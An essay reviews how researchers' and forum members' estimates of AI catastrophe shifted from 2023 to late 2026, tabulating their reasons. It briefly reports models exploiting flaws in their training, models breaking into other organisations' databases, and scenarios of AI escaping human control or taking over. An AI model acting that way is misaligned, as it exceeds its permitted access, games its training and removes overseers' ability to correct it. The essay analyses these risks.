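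Another member's p(doom) fell because politicians and the public had become willing to discuss the danger. He called the change moderate because AI also seemed to be arriving sooner. ChatGPT had made him more hopeful that training could produce well-behaved models, but he had not seen the work needed to make it polite. He later read a former DeepMind employee's account of larger models exploiting flaws in this kind of training, and decided the problem was harder than he had thought.

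In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. In a talk in early 2024, he said that a great deal had happened since but that it had not clearly raised or lowered the risk. He thought that better governance had reduced the risk, that the race between the largest technology companies had increased it, and that the move from game-playing AI to language models had done both. Language models learn a lot about human values from human writing and are not inherently agents, but they need so much computing power that once-cautious developers had come to depend on corporate partners who wanted products quickly.

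Ord kept his figure partly because he rounds to about the nearest factor of ten, so even a doubling of the risk might not change it. Some of his other reasons are now out of date. Companies now sell language models as agents, and Donald Trump has revoked the executive order that Ord counted among the improvements in governance.

Ord also distinguished two ways a risk can fall, using climate change as his example. People have lowered the risk by emitting less carbon than they might have. Scientists have also found that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon is less likely than they feared, so the danger was always smaller than they thought. Similarly, a company that delays an AI model may reduce the danger, while a discovery that models are easy to align would show that the danger was always smaller.

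Another forum member lowered his estimate from 5% to about 1%. He wrote after the Senate blocked a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and he said his figures were rough impressions that took him half an hour to write up. He was encouraged that the public had come to dislike AI, because he thought people would seize on any reason to slow it. He also thought governments might keep control over AI companies because revenue was spreading across many of them, and that forecasts of AGI seemed to be moving later, which would leave more time for regulation. He still worried about conflict between the United States and China, and about having only one chance to get AGI right.

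A reader asked why all this added up to a fall from 5% to 1%. A fall that large requires evidence more than five times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't, and no single item on his list seems that strong. If AGI now looks closer again, he should also reverse part of the change.

The forum author's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% mostly because he changed his method. Events also raised his unadjusted estimate by about five percentage points. AI had improved as fast as he feared, and models had done things they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases. But he had become more hopeful that people would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it, because accidents had come before catastrophe and both companies and officials had reacted. He still gave people only a 30% chance of stopping one. He also came to think that, if people avoid doom, the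 escape is more likely to be narrow than he had previously thought. His chance of a comfortable escape fell from about 55% to 43%, more than his unadjusted p(doom) rose.

### The alarm of late 2026

A September Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr says that people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. It attributes the change to the Hugging Face attack, similar incidents at other companies, the release of Astra and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The article concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but considers the odds worryingly high.

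Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade dates from that week. It is hard to tell whether this was an increase, because his figures from early 2024 were separate chances for three ways models could become misaligned. He has clearly revised only one of those figures since then, and he lowered it.

Other insiders' figures are no easier to combine. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate therefore depends heavily on conduct, since the 70% would no longer apply if governments or companies slowed AI down.

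Paul Christiano also said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. His latest warning has no number, covers a much shorter period and includes disasters that humanity would survive. He clearly expects danger sooner than he did, but he may not think the eventual outcome is any worse.

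The same is true of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project. His group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and escapes human control. The group moved its forecasts later in 2025. In July 2026 the employees' letter made Kokotajlo more optimistic that people would choose wisely, but by November he was more worried about the speed of AI progress. That month the group returned its forecasts to 2027, and he said he was "scared, sad, and angry".

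Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that systems produced by such a feedback loop could easily overpower humanity. Mother Jones calls METR's November report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind these warnings. The magazine adds that most people who fear an AI takeover expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

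Sceptics had reasons to stay calm. OpenAI's research had found a much smaller acceleration. Recent gains had depended on very large increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. Models also do better in tests than their effects on real-world work would suggest, and AI that helps with research may not improve itself fast enough to escape human control.

### Conduct, technical results and speed

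Sorting the reasons that people gave shows a pattern:

| Who | Change in estimate | Conduct | Technical results and model behaviour | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum member, 2023 | From 30% to 25% | Reassuring: governments took notice | Little effect | Little effect |
| Another member, 2023 | Moderate fall | Reassuring: politicians and the public took notice | Reassuring at first, then less so | Worrying |
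| Ord, 2024 | No clear change from 10% | Mixed: better governance, fiercer racing | Mixed | Mixed |
| Forum member, 2025 | From 5% to 1% | Mostly reassuring: public distrust of AI | Mixed | Reassuring: AGI seemed further off |
| Forum author, 2026 | From 37.5% to 42.2% before adjustments | Reassuring: people reacted to accidents | Worrying: models broke into systems | Worrying |
| Hubinger, 2024 to 2025 | One of three figures fell from 5–10% to 1–5% | Not a stated reason | Reassuring | Not a stated reason |
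| Kokotajlo, 2026 | No new figure | Reassuring: employees signed the letter | Not a stated reason | Worrying |

When these people cited conduct, they mostly cited good conduct. This does not show that conduct has been good on the whole, because they had already assumed that companies would race and governments would be slow to act, so only better behaviour could surprise them. Others did report bad surprises, and one of the forum members in 2023 had also lost some confidence in Sam Altman.

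The late-2026 warnings relied most on the speed of AI progress. That is partly a reason about conduct too, because the danger depends on how quickly governments respond. If AI progress doubles in speed, a law that takes three years to pass arrives after six years' worth of progress at the old rate. Someone who expects governments to react within months of an accident can worry much less about the same acceleration. The September warnings were more about behaviour, both of OpenAI's agents and of the companies racing to build such agents.

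### Whether people moved the way they already leaned

Some people moved further in the direction they already leaned. The forum member who started at 5% went lower, while Christiano and Kokotajlo, who were already worried, became more alarmed. In November, pessimists could cite METR's finding of a twofold speed-up, and sceptics could cite OpenAI's finding of a small one.

But several people moved the other way. The forum author with an estimate of 3.38% raised it fivefold, and two members with higher estimates lowered theirs in 2023. Hubinger lowered one of his figures, and Roger Dearnaley, who reviewed the progress of alignment research in 2026, has at least halved his p(doom). Mother Jones also found that some formerly sceptical observers had been partly persuaded. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier again, which gives more confidence in his reasoning than steady movement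 in one direction would have.

People who disagree about how hard alignment is can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same pause, so moving further in the direction they already lean is not always a mistake.

These people are not a representative sample. People whose p(doom) has jumped are more likely to write about it than people whose estimate has stayed the same. If 100 researchers became more worried and 100 became less worried, but the first group were four times as likely to say so publicly, readers would see four alarming statements for every reassuring one.

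Some people also spoke out because others had. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts in September 2026 prompted other employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give their own warnings. Later that month the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of the same three companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Palisade says its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

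The interviews help explain why particular insiders are afraid, but they cannot show how many of their colleagues became more or less afraid in 2026. Measuring that would take another survey like the one AI Impacts ran in December 2024, with the same question and more respondents from the companies building the most capable models.
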